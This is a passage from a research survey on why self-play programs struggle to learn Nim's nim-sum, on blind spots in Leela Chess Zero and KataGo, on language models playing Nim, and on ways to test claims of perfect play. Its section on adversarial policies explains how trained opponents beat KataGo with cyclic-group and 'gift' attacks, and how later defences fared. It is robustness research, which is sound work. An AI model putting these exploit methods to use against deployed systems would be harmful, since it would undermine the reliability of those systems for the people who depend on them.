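One policy isn't enough, because replaying it gives the same digit again. Changing one heap before the replay doesn't help, since the player could have predicted the effect from that heap alone. Riis proves that, on large boards with four-digit heaps, players who use only one of these policies and interpret the result with a shallow network can find a winning move in at most slightly more than 2 out of 15 winning positions.

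Riis trained one network on 200,000 examples to imitate four such policies, for one, two, four and eight counters. The program then classified 2,000 positions, half of them losing. It played up to four games from each position and labelled it "winning" as soon as the first player won a game. It classified all 2,000 correctly, using an average of 2.87 games per position. With the take-one policy alone, accuracy was 76.8%, because that policy misses every winning position with an even nim-sum.

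Although the network's final answers were all correct, its versions of the four-counter and eight-counter policies produced the correct winner in only 73.5% and 74% of positions. Those errors must all have come from the 1,000 winning positions, because a single error in a losing position would have made the final answer wrong too. Each of the two policies was therefore wrong in slightly more than half of the winning positions. An earlier game had usually settled the final answer by then. But choosing a move requires every digit, so this network would often have chosen badly.

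Self-play is also unlikely to produce such policies, because taking two counters whenever possible is a poor way to play Nim and AlphaZero trains its policy towards moves that its search rates highly. The search usually stops at an estimate from the value network instead of playing the game out.

### Reading the heaps one at a time

In the third method, a recurrent network carries out the loop from the Python solver. The network reads one heap at a time and keeps a running XOR in its memory. On heaps of 1, 4 and 7, the running XOR goes from 0 to 1, then 5, then 2. The network then reads the heaps again and picks the first one that gets smaller when XORed with the result. Both 1 ⊕ 2 = 3 and 4 ⊕ 2 = 6 are larger than the original heaps, so it picks the 7 and cuts it to 7 ⊕ 2 = 5.

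Each step is simple, but the number of steps grows with the board. Riis's construction takes $2N + 2$ steps for $N$ heaps, or 42 for 20 heaps. The memory hardly grows, because the network stores only the running XOR, the chosen move and a counter.

The idea of giving the heaps to a recurrent network one by one goes back to the discussion of Friedman's challenge. John Schulman, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, suggested it in correspondence that Friedman reproduced in October 2017. According to Riis, Schulman also reported preliminary experiments on learning nim-sums from correct labels. Riis describes exactly the steps such a network would take, but didn't train one.

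Recurrence alone isn't enough, because the LSTM that failed on seven heaps was recurrent. But it read the board one counter at a time, so it had to learn to count each heap in binary as well as to combine the heaps. It also learned from unreliable game results, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues used correct answers to train their recurrent networks on similar sums. Giving the LSTM whole heaps in binary, with the rest of the self-play program unchanged, would show how much the input format contributed to the failure.

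### Ignoring the order of the heaps

Zhou and Riis's LSTM had to learn to ignore the order of the heaps. They suggest two designs that would ignore it from the start: Deep Sets, a 2017 design for data without an order, and a transformer that receives no information about each item's position. They left both for future work.

The reduction could be large. The seven-heap board has 645,120 positions, but only 21,318 different collections of heap sizes. If the program played about 50,000 training games, as estimated earlier, it had roughly 38 training examples per collection, compared with 1.2 per ordered position. Thirty-eight is more examples per case than the LSTM had on six heaps, where it did better.

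A Deep Sets network passes every heap through the same small network, adds up the outputs, and gives the total to a second network. The small network could turn a heap into its binary digits, and the total would then be the number of 1s in each column. This removes the problem of finding which bits belong together. The second network still has to learn whether each count is odd or even, which changes every time the count goes up by one. With seven heaps, the counts only run from 0 to 7, so the network could memorise the eight answers, but that would not ensure it got a count of 8 right on a larger board.

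The policy output also needs care, because each move must specify a heap. A suitable network would score the moves in each heap using that heap's size and the shared total. None of this improves the labels, so the network could still learn errors from wrong game results.

### Starting self-play from other positions

AlphaZero starts every training game from the same position and chooses moves at random only near the beginning. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, point out that this leaves positions deep in the game poorly explored. Each game also yields only one noisy result, however many positions it contains.

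Their program, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of earlier positions. Each training game begins from the normal start with a fixed probability, and otherwise from a position drawn from the archive. One version stores positions that came up in games, and another stores positions that the search examined. Training is otherwise the same as AlphaZero's. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of training and won more games when the two played each other.

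Some programs vary the starting position in other ways. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes how KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, either plays some quick moves with its policy network first or starts from a slightly changed position from an earlier game. It also describes a 2023 method by Björnsson that begins with late-game positions and gradually moves back towards the opening.

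Björnsson's order looks well suited to Nim. A full seven-heap game takes about 16 moves. In the same number of moves, a program could play four games of four moves each and get four results, with fewer chances for a blunder in each game. It could master positions with five counters before starting any games from six. It wouldn't need an archive, because any set of heap sizes is a legal starting position.

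These methods supply better training data, but they give the network no hint about the nim-sum. They should help most if wrong labels or poor coverage caused the failure, and least if gradient descent can't find the rule even from good data. Trudeau and Bowling didn't test Nim. Kong and colleagues didn't compare Go-Exploit with their oracle labels on Chomp, but they say such a comparison would help separate the effect of better positions from that of better labels.

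### Training on the intermediate steps

Adding intermediate results to the training data turns one long parity into a chain of short ones that gradient descent can learn. In Nim with heaps of 1, 4 and 7, the labels would be the running XORs 1, 5 and 2, instead of only the final 2.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that a network can learn the parity of a secret half of $d$ bits in a number of training updates that grows only polynomially with $d$, if it is given the partial results as extra labels. Without those labels, it stays close to chance unless the number of updates is exponential in $d$.

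Later work extended this to transformers that write out their reasoning one step at a time (chain of thought). In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), the transformer combines the bits in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so 32 bits take five rounds. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent trains a single-layer transformer to compute parity this way. It also shows that a transformer trained only on an easier task can solve parity without further training when it is applied repeatedly, with each answer fed back in.

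Networks do learn when they are given the intermediate steps, at least in theorems about simplified training, but someone has to provide those steps. In Nim the steps are running totals taken from Bouton's solution, so a programmer who supplies them has given the program most of the strategy. AlphaZero's self-play can't supply them, because it produces only wins, losses and visit counts.

A program could in principle find the partial results by playing. The nim-sum of a few heaps is the size of the one extra heap that turns them into a losing position. For heaps of 1 and 4, adding a heap of 5 makes the position losing, and no other size does. A program that judged small positions correctly could try each size and use the one that works as a label for larger positions. But something would have to direct the program to look for this number, and a programmer who does so has supplied the main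 idea of Sprague-Grundy theory.

### Language models that already know the rule

General-purpose language models don't have to discover the nim-sum, because their training text almost certainly explains it. They can also turn the rule into a working program. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote out the weights of a perfect three-heap Nim network, and Garrido Merchán reports that two coding agents running other companies' models did the same. The two agents worked separately, and their brief left out the XOR formula. Both their networks were right in all 512 positions.

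Playing the game move by move is a different test, since a model might state the rule correctly but misapply it. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had nine language models play from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, in the variant where the player who takes the last counter loses. Each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent and 100 against one that moved at random, going first in half of them. The starting position is losing for the first player, so no model can win more than 50 games against the perfect opponent.

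They also disguised the game in three ways that kept the positions and moves equivalent. The heaps became light bulbs that the players dimmed in one version, and characters running across a grid in another. The third version, in which the players added stones to piles until the piles reached fixed sizes, caused the most trouble.

| Model | Wins against perfect play (at most 50) | Losses to random play (of 100) | Best moves when adding stones | Reasoning that named Nim when adding stones |
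|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 44 | 4 | 97.9% | 95.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47 | 5 | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 50 | 0 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 | 12 | 96.1% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 50 | 2 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 0 | 100% | 98.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50 | 1 | 99.2% | 71.3% |

The three strongest models, at the bottom of the table, won every winnable game against a perfect opponent and played almost as well when the game was disguised. Rada and Lisý note that GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 played almost perfectly even though they named Nim in only about three quarters of their reasoning summaries. They take this as a sign that the models reason about the position instead of recalling the game. But, as they acknowledge, a model can recognise a game without naming it, so the evidence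 is fairly weak.

Results against the perfect opponent also overstate how well some models play. GPT-5 mini won 49 of the 50 winnable games and chose a best move 99.3% of the time, yet it lost 12 games to an opponent that moved at random. A player that never missed a winning move would lose to a random opponent only if that opponent happened to find the right reply every time. The chance of that from this board is at most 1 in 27 when the player goes first and zero when it goes second, so such a player would expect fewer than two losses in 100 games. GPT-5 mini must therefore have missed winning moves in most of the games it lost, which means it was close to being a champion on this board but was not an expert.

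The board is also small, with 384 positions, and appears in the film *Last Year at Marienbad*, so the training text may well contain its winning moves. A model could also work through many of the possible continuations in its written reasoning, without using the nim-sum. The models wrote a lot for each move, averaging about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 2,000 for GPT-5.4 and nearly 12,000 for GPT-5 nano. Rada and Lisý suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro computed the nim-sum more directly, but they didn't check which method the models used. Random boards with 20 or more heaps would be a much better test, because recall and search would help little there.

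The same three leading language models lost all 30 of their Connect Four games against a tree search with 5,000 simulations per move, usually after about ten moves of their own. Self-play programs show the opposite pattern, playing Connect Four well and large Nim boards badly. Rada and Lisý suggest that language models find it easier to apply a known formula than to judge positions on a board. These results do not meet Friedman's challenge, because the models almost certainly had the strategy already. A fair test would require an impartial game with a short solution that nobody has published.

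## Blind spots in strong chess and Go programs

Self-play programs can beat any human at chess and Go, but they reliably misplay some positions in both games. Zhou and Riis see these blind spots as related to the failure on Nim. Some of the chess examples involve parity, but nobody has shown that parity plays a role in the most thoroughly studied blind spot, which is in Go.

### Where chess turns on parity

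Parity matters in chess because of zugzwang, a situation in which a player would be safe if they could pass, but every legal move makes things worse. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other. The player to move must leave their own pawn unguarded, and loses the game.

If the position also has pawns that face each other far from the kings and can advance only one square at a time, the winner depends on whether the number of empty squares between the pawns is odd or even. Each advance fills one of those squares and passes the turn. With three empty squares, the player to move makes the first and third advances, and the opponent then has to move a king. With four, the opponent makes the last advance, and the player who started the advances has to move a king.

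In chess, a waiting move is one that does nothing except pass the turn. A king can get the same effect by moving in a triangle and returning to its square in three moves, while the opposing king can only step back and forth between two squares. The position is then the same as before, except that the other player has to move.

Zhou and Riis built a chess position that includes a Nim-like game and gave it to Leela Chess Zero. On the right side of the board, whoever moves first loses. On the left, the pawns' few spare moves work roughly like Nim with heaps of three and two, where players may take only one or two counters at a time. White wins by advancing a pawn from c3 to c4, which is equivalent to taking one counter from the heap of three.

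Leela's policy network gave this move a prior of 20.7% and the losing move a2–a4 a prior of 50.4%. The value network was much more accurate, putting White's winning chances at 90% after the right move and 18% after the wrong one, so the search corrected the mistake after only a few simulations.

The chess position doesn't imitate Nim exactly. In the heap game, taking both counters from the heap of two would also win, because it leaves a heap of three and the player can take whatever the opponent leaves of it. The matching chess move, a2–a4, is the move the policy network rated highest, but it loses. A pawn can advance two squares only from its starting square, and White's pawn on c3 has already moved. Black can advance one square on that file, and White can't reply by advancing the last two squares, so the position is partisan. The network's error concerned a fine point about spare moves,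 which is quite different from failing to compute a nim-sum.

### Forced mates that long searches missed

Another of Zhou and Riis's positions comes from a game between Leela and Stockfish. White can force checkmate in five moves, starting with a move to c2. The policy network gave that move a prior of 16.5%, compared with 35.9% for a check on a5. After more than a million nodes (positions examined), the search hadn't found the mate. Zhou and Riis say a traditional chess engine would find it almost instantly.

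The search probably went wrong in the moves after c2. The move to c2 had a prior of 16.5% and a value estimate almost equal to the favourite's, so it should have received at least hundreds of visits. On the five-heap Nim board, by contrast, a tiny prior kept the search away from the winning move.

*Chess AI* (Maharaj et al., 2021) reports a clearer case of this in a composed puzzle. Leela examined 60 million nodes without finding a forced mate. It spent 92.5% of them on a capture on e3 and 7.4%, or more than four million, on the check on f6 that starts the mate. The mating line includes a sacrifice when the attacker is already behind in material, and the line looks bad until the search covers the whole mate. Nothing in either mating position obviously depends on parity.

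A few chosen positions can show that blind spots exist, but not how common they are. Zhou and Riis write that Leela generally struggles with zugzwang and waiting moves, but they give no error rate for such positions. Their network dates from 2021, and they kept it in the version of the paper published in 2026. Leela has used transformer networks since 2022. According to a Leela project post quoted by smatovic in *Lc0 Blog Post*, the strongest of these was nearly 300 Elo points better without search than the best network of the older type, which corresponds to an expected score of about 85% against the older network.

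### Chess endgames with known answers

Endgame tables let researchers count mistakes over whole classes of positions. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every non-trivial position in nine endgames with three or four pieces, including the kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested a strong network from the same series as the one Zhou and Riis used, and a weak network that had received only 60 training updates from a random start.

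Adding up their results for the six four-piece endgames, which have 20.6 million positions between them, gives these totals:

| Network | Search | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | none | 2,061,880 | 10% |
| Weak | 400 simulations | 171,936 | 0.8% |
| Strong | none | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong | 400 simulations | 714 | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made a mistake in about one in 29,000 positions, and it made none in the three-piece endgames. Training and search both helped a great deal, unlike on seven-heap Nim.

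Leela's error rate was highest, with and without search, when each side had a king and one pawn. This fits Zhou and Riis's claim, since zugzwang is common in such endings. But these endings also involve long pawn races, and Haque and colleagues didn't sort the mistakes by cause. A researcher could use a table to find every zugzwang, by comparing the result of each position with the result when the other player is to move, and then check whether Leela's mistakes cluster there.

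In some positions, short searches did worse than the policy network alone. In one, the network gave the winning pawn move a slightly higher probability, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only drew. From 2,700 simulations on, the search chose correctly. In another position, the network's top move only drew, and the search also chose a drawing move until about 12,000 simulations. Longer searches found a correct move in every case that Haque and colleagues followed up.

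Later tests are harder to compare. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, 2023) included endgames with five pieces and set both programs to a rating of 2850, well below full strength. Without search, Leela's move was wrong in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. Stockfish, which has a much smaller network and a different kind of search, did slightly worse, at 1.47% and 1.67%. Networks with designs other than AlphaZero's therefore also misjudge some endgames.

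### Go endgames that split into parts

The Go position most like a Nim board is an endgame in which the remaining fights are separate. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used 22 composed problems of this kind, in which White moves first and can win by half a point, along with modified versions in which safe stones wall off each fight. An exact solver can then analyse each fight separately and combine the results, much as a Nim player combines heaps. But the fights are partisan, so their values are more complicated than heap sizes.

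Most of these problems have only one or two winning moves. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the original problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits (simulations) per move. Longer searches, up to 102,400 visits, first raised the success rate and then lowered it. In one problem, nearly all visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move.

KataGo did much better on 126 positions taken from perfect play in nine of the modified problems. With 100 visits, it chose a winning move in 98% of them. Many of these positions had between four and ten winning moves. When Husna and Müller had KataGo play from such positions against the exact solver, with 500 visits per move, it won 90.8% of the games.

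KataGo made mistakes in some simple endgames with long corridors of similar value, where it often preferred a plain capture worth slightly less than the best move. This is an error in comparing close values and doesn't involve parity. These endgames still resemble Nim in that the right move depends on all the fights together, and the smallest slip in any of them changes the winner. The test used only 22 composed problems, so the low scores are weak evidence about KataGo's play in ordinary games.

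### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

A program's blind spots may never show up in normal games, so some researchers search for them deliberately. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan and colleagues (2022) added one or two meaningless stones to Go positions and looked for cases where a strong program then made a mistake obvious even to a beginner. In 58% of a set of self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, they could add two such stones and make KataGo, using 50 simulations per move, play a losing move. Amateur players who checked the examples agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior. Because the researchers were searching for failures, the 58% isn't an estimate of how often KataGo blunders in ordinary play.

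In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves. Ordinary self-play search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the program does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

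In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network badly overestimates the safety of this ring, which researchers call a cyclic group.

The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The adversary could beat KataGo even at ten million visits. It otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of its creators learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

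The weakness isn't limited to KataGo. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer David Wu, posting as lightvector, recalled finding it in other self-play programs, including Leela Zero and ELF, around 2020 or 2021. That was before anyone had trained an adversary to exploit it.

### Defences and new attacks

Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its training games from positions with cyclic groups, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games on the project's website, even without search.

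Tseng and colleagues then tested whether KataGo could withstand adversaries trained against the improved networks. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, while a convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step.

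| Network under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
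| After nine rounds of training | cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the researchers worked. A different adversary produced the higher figure for May 2024, so the increase doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to attack.

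In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This is a strange mistake, since KataGo trained with that rule and receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the exchange wouldn't benefit KataGo.

The attacks also took fairly little computation. The gift adversary needed 6% as much as KataGo's training, and the separate adversary in the table needed less than 5% as much as the network it attacked. People could also reproduce some of these attacks. In a March 2024 game, Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, beat the December 2023 network by hand, although KataGo was using only one visit per move.

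The defences made attacks harder, and each network learned to handle the adversaries it had trained against. But what it learned didn't carry over well to rings of other sizes and shapes, even though these variations look minor to a person and require much the same defence.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause. They suggest that self-play is a likely cause, because it gives a program little incentive to explore unusual shapes. They didn't train a comparable program without self-play to test this.

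In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) report some evidence that self-play is not the whole explanation. They trained two networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players, and tested them on 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary. The "attack probability" was 70.44% for a purely convolutional network and 23.91% for one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. So a network can misjudge rings after learning only from human games, where large rings are presumably also rare, and the choice of network matters somewhat. But these attacks were recorded, and Tseng and colleagues found that a fixed attack is much easier to resist than one trained to beat that particular network.

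### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo moved to transformer networks in mid-2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of fresh adversaries against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. The 78% win rate against Tseng and colleagues' transformer doesn't show how those networks would do, because that program was considerably weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search and had no special training on rings.

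Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who once lost to AlphaGo, thinks the weakness is still there. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, reports his livestream claim that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. He says a player can make messy, senseless-looking moves and let the program follow along until it loses, even after giving it a nine-stone head start. This sounds like the attacks above, but the report doesn't identify the program version or include any games.

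A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a more conventional way. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start and won the last game by avoiding fights and securing territory. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours. The article describes no cyclic attack, and KataGo's losses don't necessarily reveal a blind spot, because it started well behind.

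### Rare shapes and nim-sums

Self-play trains a program mostly on the positions that its own good play reaches, so it can be a champion, or close to one, without being an expert. This probably contributes to the failures in both chess and Go. Haque and colleagues grouped endgame positions by the number of moves to mate and found that Leela's policy network made more errors in groups with fewer positions. However, they counted positions in the endgame tables and left for future work how often each group came up in training. Chomp gives similar indirect evidence, since the program that played perfect games on the 10×11 board still made mistakes in random positions.

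KataGo plays openings extremely well and fails when an opponent leads it into unusual positions. In seven-heap Nim, the networks gave no useful guidance even in the opening position, where every training game began, so the rarity of positions in training can't explain that failure.

Training examples also help much more in Go than in Nim. KataGo learned to handle the original cyclic attack after training in which less than one percent of its games started from suitable positions, though it remained vulnerable to variants. Riis's network learned very little about 20-heap Nim from correct labels alone.

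KataGo's mistake on the perturbed Go positions is nearly the opposite of the one in Nim. Lan and colleagues added stones that shouldn't affect the choice of move, and KataGo changed its move anyway. A Nim network is more likely to treat two positions alike when a difference of one counter changes the winner.

Wu has offered two explanations for KataGo's errors with rings, neither of which involves parity. In a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu argued that the loop itself must cause the errors, because KataGo solves otherwise similar problems when no large loop is present. According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu also suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups.

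A ring resembles a nim-sum in that it depends on the whole chain of stones, and removing one stone can open it. But most groups in Go aren't large rings, so a network that can't recognise one still evaluates nearly every position well. In Nim, a network that ignores a single heap can lose all information about who is winning.

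## How to check a claim of superhuman or perfect play

KataGo plays better Go than any human but loses to a program that amateurs can beat. "Superhuman" and "unbeatable" are therefore separate claims, and playing an optimal move in every position is an even stricter standard.

A superhuman program beats the best human players. Kong and colleagues also call a program superhuman if it beats strong practical baselines, so checking the claim means finding out which opponents the program beat. A claim of superhuman play makes no sense for Nim, because anyone who knows Bouton's method already plays perfectly.

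Garrido Merchán uses three standard terms for how much people know about perfect play in a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if they know only who wins with perfect play, as with Chomp on a large rectangle. It is weakly solved if they have a strategy at the champion level of mastery, and strongly solved if they have one at the expert level.

Checkers is only weakly solved, although Garrido Merchán calls it "completely solved". Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play from the start leads to a draw. Their database covers only positions with ten pieces or fewer, which make up 39 trillion of the game's roughly $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions.

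Match results only show how a program performed against the people it played. They can disprove a claim of perfect play but can't prove one, because those opponents may never have reached the positions that the program gets wrong.

### The Ataraxos match

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned from 163 million games of self-play. In July 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

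The match gave Niemeijer a fair chance to find weaknesses. The games took place over three weeks so he could rest and prepare, and he knew the program's strategy would not change. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the project's archive of the games, reports that the former world champion Vincent de Boer considered the fixed strategy a large handicap.

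The score is unlikely to be due to luck. If each of the 16 decisive games had been a coin toss, the chance of winning at least 15 would be 17/65,536, or about 0.00026, which matches the figure Sokota and colleagues give. They point out that the games weren't independent, because Niemeijer adapted as he played. That should have helped him, so the result is good evidence that Ataraxos was the stronger player.

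The 20-game series is much weaker evidence about how often Ataraxos can lose. If the games are treated as independent, one loss in 20 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 22%. The series also covered only about 12,000 moves, in a game with more than $10^{33}$ piece configurations. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship, which tested it against a wider range of playing styles.

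Neither event tested Ataraxos against an opponent trained to beat it. This matters because its search estimates the hidden pieces using a network trained on self-play games. Sokota and colleagues tried to help that network cope with opponents who play very differently. Still, one person has little time to discover the most unusual ways to play. KataGo had also beaten strong players for years before a trained adversary exposed its weakness.

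Ataraxos's 15 wins in the match can't show that it plays perfectly either. Its single loss isn't evidence against perfect play, because even a perfect Stratego player would sometimes lose. With hidden information, a predictable player is easy to exploit, so perfect play generally involves some random choices. In the long run, no opponent would come out ahead of a perfect player if the two took turns to start.

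A longer match gives a more precise estimate of a program's win rate. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their program beat the two strongest human players of this online strategy game 189–67 and 32–18. Based on the longer match, its win rate against that player is about 74%, give or take five points. The shorter match is less conclusive, since a program evenly matched with its opponent would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. The program also came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, where it faced many more opponents.

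### Comparing moves with an oracle

To grade a single move with an oracle, let $v(s)$ be the value of position $s$ to the player about to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Let $s'$ be the position after the program's move. The move is optimal if

$$-v(s') = v(s),$$

which means that it gives nothing away. An expert satisfies this equation in every legal position.

In a losing Nim position, every move counts as correct because all of them lose against perfect play, so the score should exclude these positions. The researcher also has to decide whether a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake. This choice changed the Connect Four scores considerably.

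Nim's oracle needs almost no computation, but the Chomp solver has to store a value for every shape it evaluates, and the number of shapes grows exponentially with the size of the board.

Oracles can be wrong too. Zhou and Riis's published list of winning moves for the seven-heap board includes a losing move. Garrido Merchán guarded against such errors by writing the oracles separately from the networks and, for the chess endgames, by comparing the number of positions with an independent count and the longest forced mate with a result from a 1970 thesis.

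A high score on single moves doesn't guarantee good results in whole games. Two of Garrido Merchán's hand-built chess endgame networks succeeded 84.9% and 100% of the time at a one-move tactic, but 0.57% and 9.13% of the time in full play against an opponent. Kong and colleagues therefore also recorded where the first mistake in each game occurred and the longest run of moves without one.

The test positions shouldn't all come from the program's own games. The 10×11 Chomp program, for example, played perfect games but made mistakes in positions reached by random moves. Random moves are easy to generate, but they also produce a narrow selection of positions. A better test also includes positions from human games, games against weak opponents and endgames, with a separate score for each source.

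### What a clean sample can miss

Suppose a program errs in a fraction $p$ of positions, and a researcher tests $n$ positions drawn independently at random. The chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. If the researcher finds no errors, the error rate is therefore at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

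If a program makes no errors on 1,000 randomly sampled positions, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.3%. The 9×10 Chomp program matched its oracle on 34 random positions, which gives a bound of about 9%, and it made a mistake in 26 of 60 complete games. The bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from. It also requires independent draws, so 1,000 positions from 20 games count as far fewer than 1,000.

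A small error rate can hide a fatal weakness even when the sampling is done properly. A program could play the seven-heap Nim board perfectly except that, when exactly two unequal heaps are left, it takes one counter from the smaller heap. The only winning move is to make the heaps equal, so the program's move always loses against perfect play.

With starting heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, there are 973 positions with exactly two heaps left. The heaps are equal in 91 of them, which leaves 882 positions where the program errs. That is 0.137% of the board's 645,120 positions. The chance that 1,000 uniformly random positions include none of them is

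$$\left(1 - \frac{882}{645{,}120}\right)^{1000} \approx 25\%.$$

So one test in four would find nothing. The bound of 0.3% would be correct, since the true error rate is less than half of that. Yet an opponent who knows the flaw can win every game. If the opponent goes first, ordinary perfect play is enough. If the program goes first, the opponent always leaves at least two heaps with more than one counter, until it faces only two or three heaps. With three heaps it removes one entirely, and with two equal heaps it takes a single counter. Either way, the program then faces two unequal heaps and makes its mistake.

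Testing about 2,200 random positions would give a 95% chance of finding the flaw. Testing two-heap positions separately would find it immediately. So would checking a few complete games, since every game on this board passes through a two-heap position. Other flaws might appear only on crowded boards that good play never reaches, and checking complete games would miss those.

### Testing the network without the search

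A program can play well because its network is accurate or because its search makes up for a poor network. A claim about what the program has learned should therefore be tested on the network without search, and a claim about playing strength on the full program with its usual search.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes how to test the policy and value networks of AlphaZero and Leela separately. To test the policy network, the researcher limits the search to one position, so that only the priors affect the choice of move. To test the value network, the researcher has the program evaluate the position after each legal move once and pick the move with the best evaluation. This takes 49 evaluations in the opening position of the seven-heap board, while the full version of AlphaZero used 400 simulations per move.

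*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that even in tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero played optimally with search but considerably worse when it chose moves from its policy network alone. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked the networks on every legal tic-tac-toe position and found many where the policy network picked a winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Testing only complete games played with search would have missed both problems.

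These tests are easy to run, but good results for each part of a program don't guarantee that the whole program plays well. In some chess endgames, a short search replaced Leela's correct first choice with a worse move.

### Training an opponent to find losses

Another test is to freeze the program, including its search settings, and train an adversary against it, as researchers did with KataGo. In the Nim example above, the adversary would probably learn quickly to leave two unequal heaps, because it would win every time it did.

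Training an adversary against a program is the most direct test of whether anyone can exploit it, and it needs no oracle. It takes much more compute than grading a thousand moves, though the attacks on KataGo used little compared with the program's own training. The researcher also has to train a new adversary after every fix, as KataGo's defences showed.

If the adversary fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the attack was, so a report should give the adversary's training budget, its access to the program's network, and how much search each side used. In a game like Nim, a single loss from a winning position proves that the program isn't an expert. In Stratego, the adversary has to win more often than it loses over many games.

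### Consistency checks without an oracle

The exact value of most chess positions is unknown, but some pairs of positions must have the same value. If a program evaluates the two positions in such a pair differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero with 400 search nodes per position.

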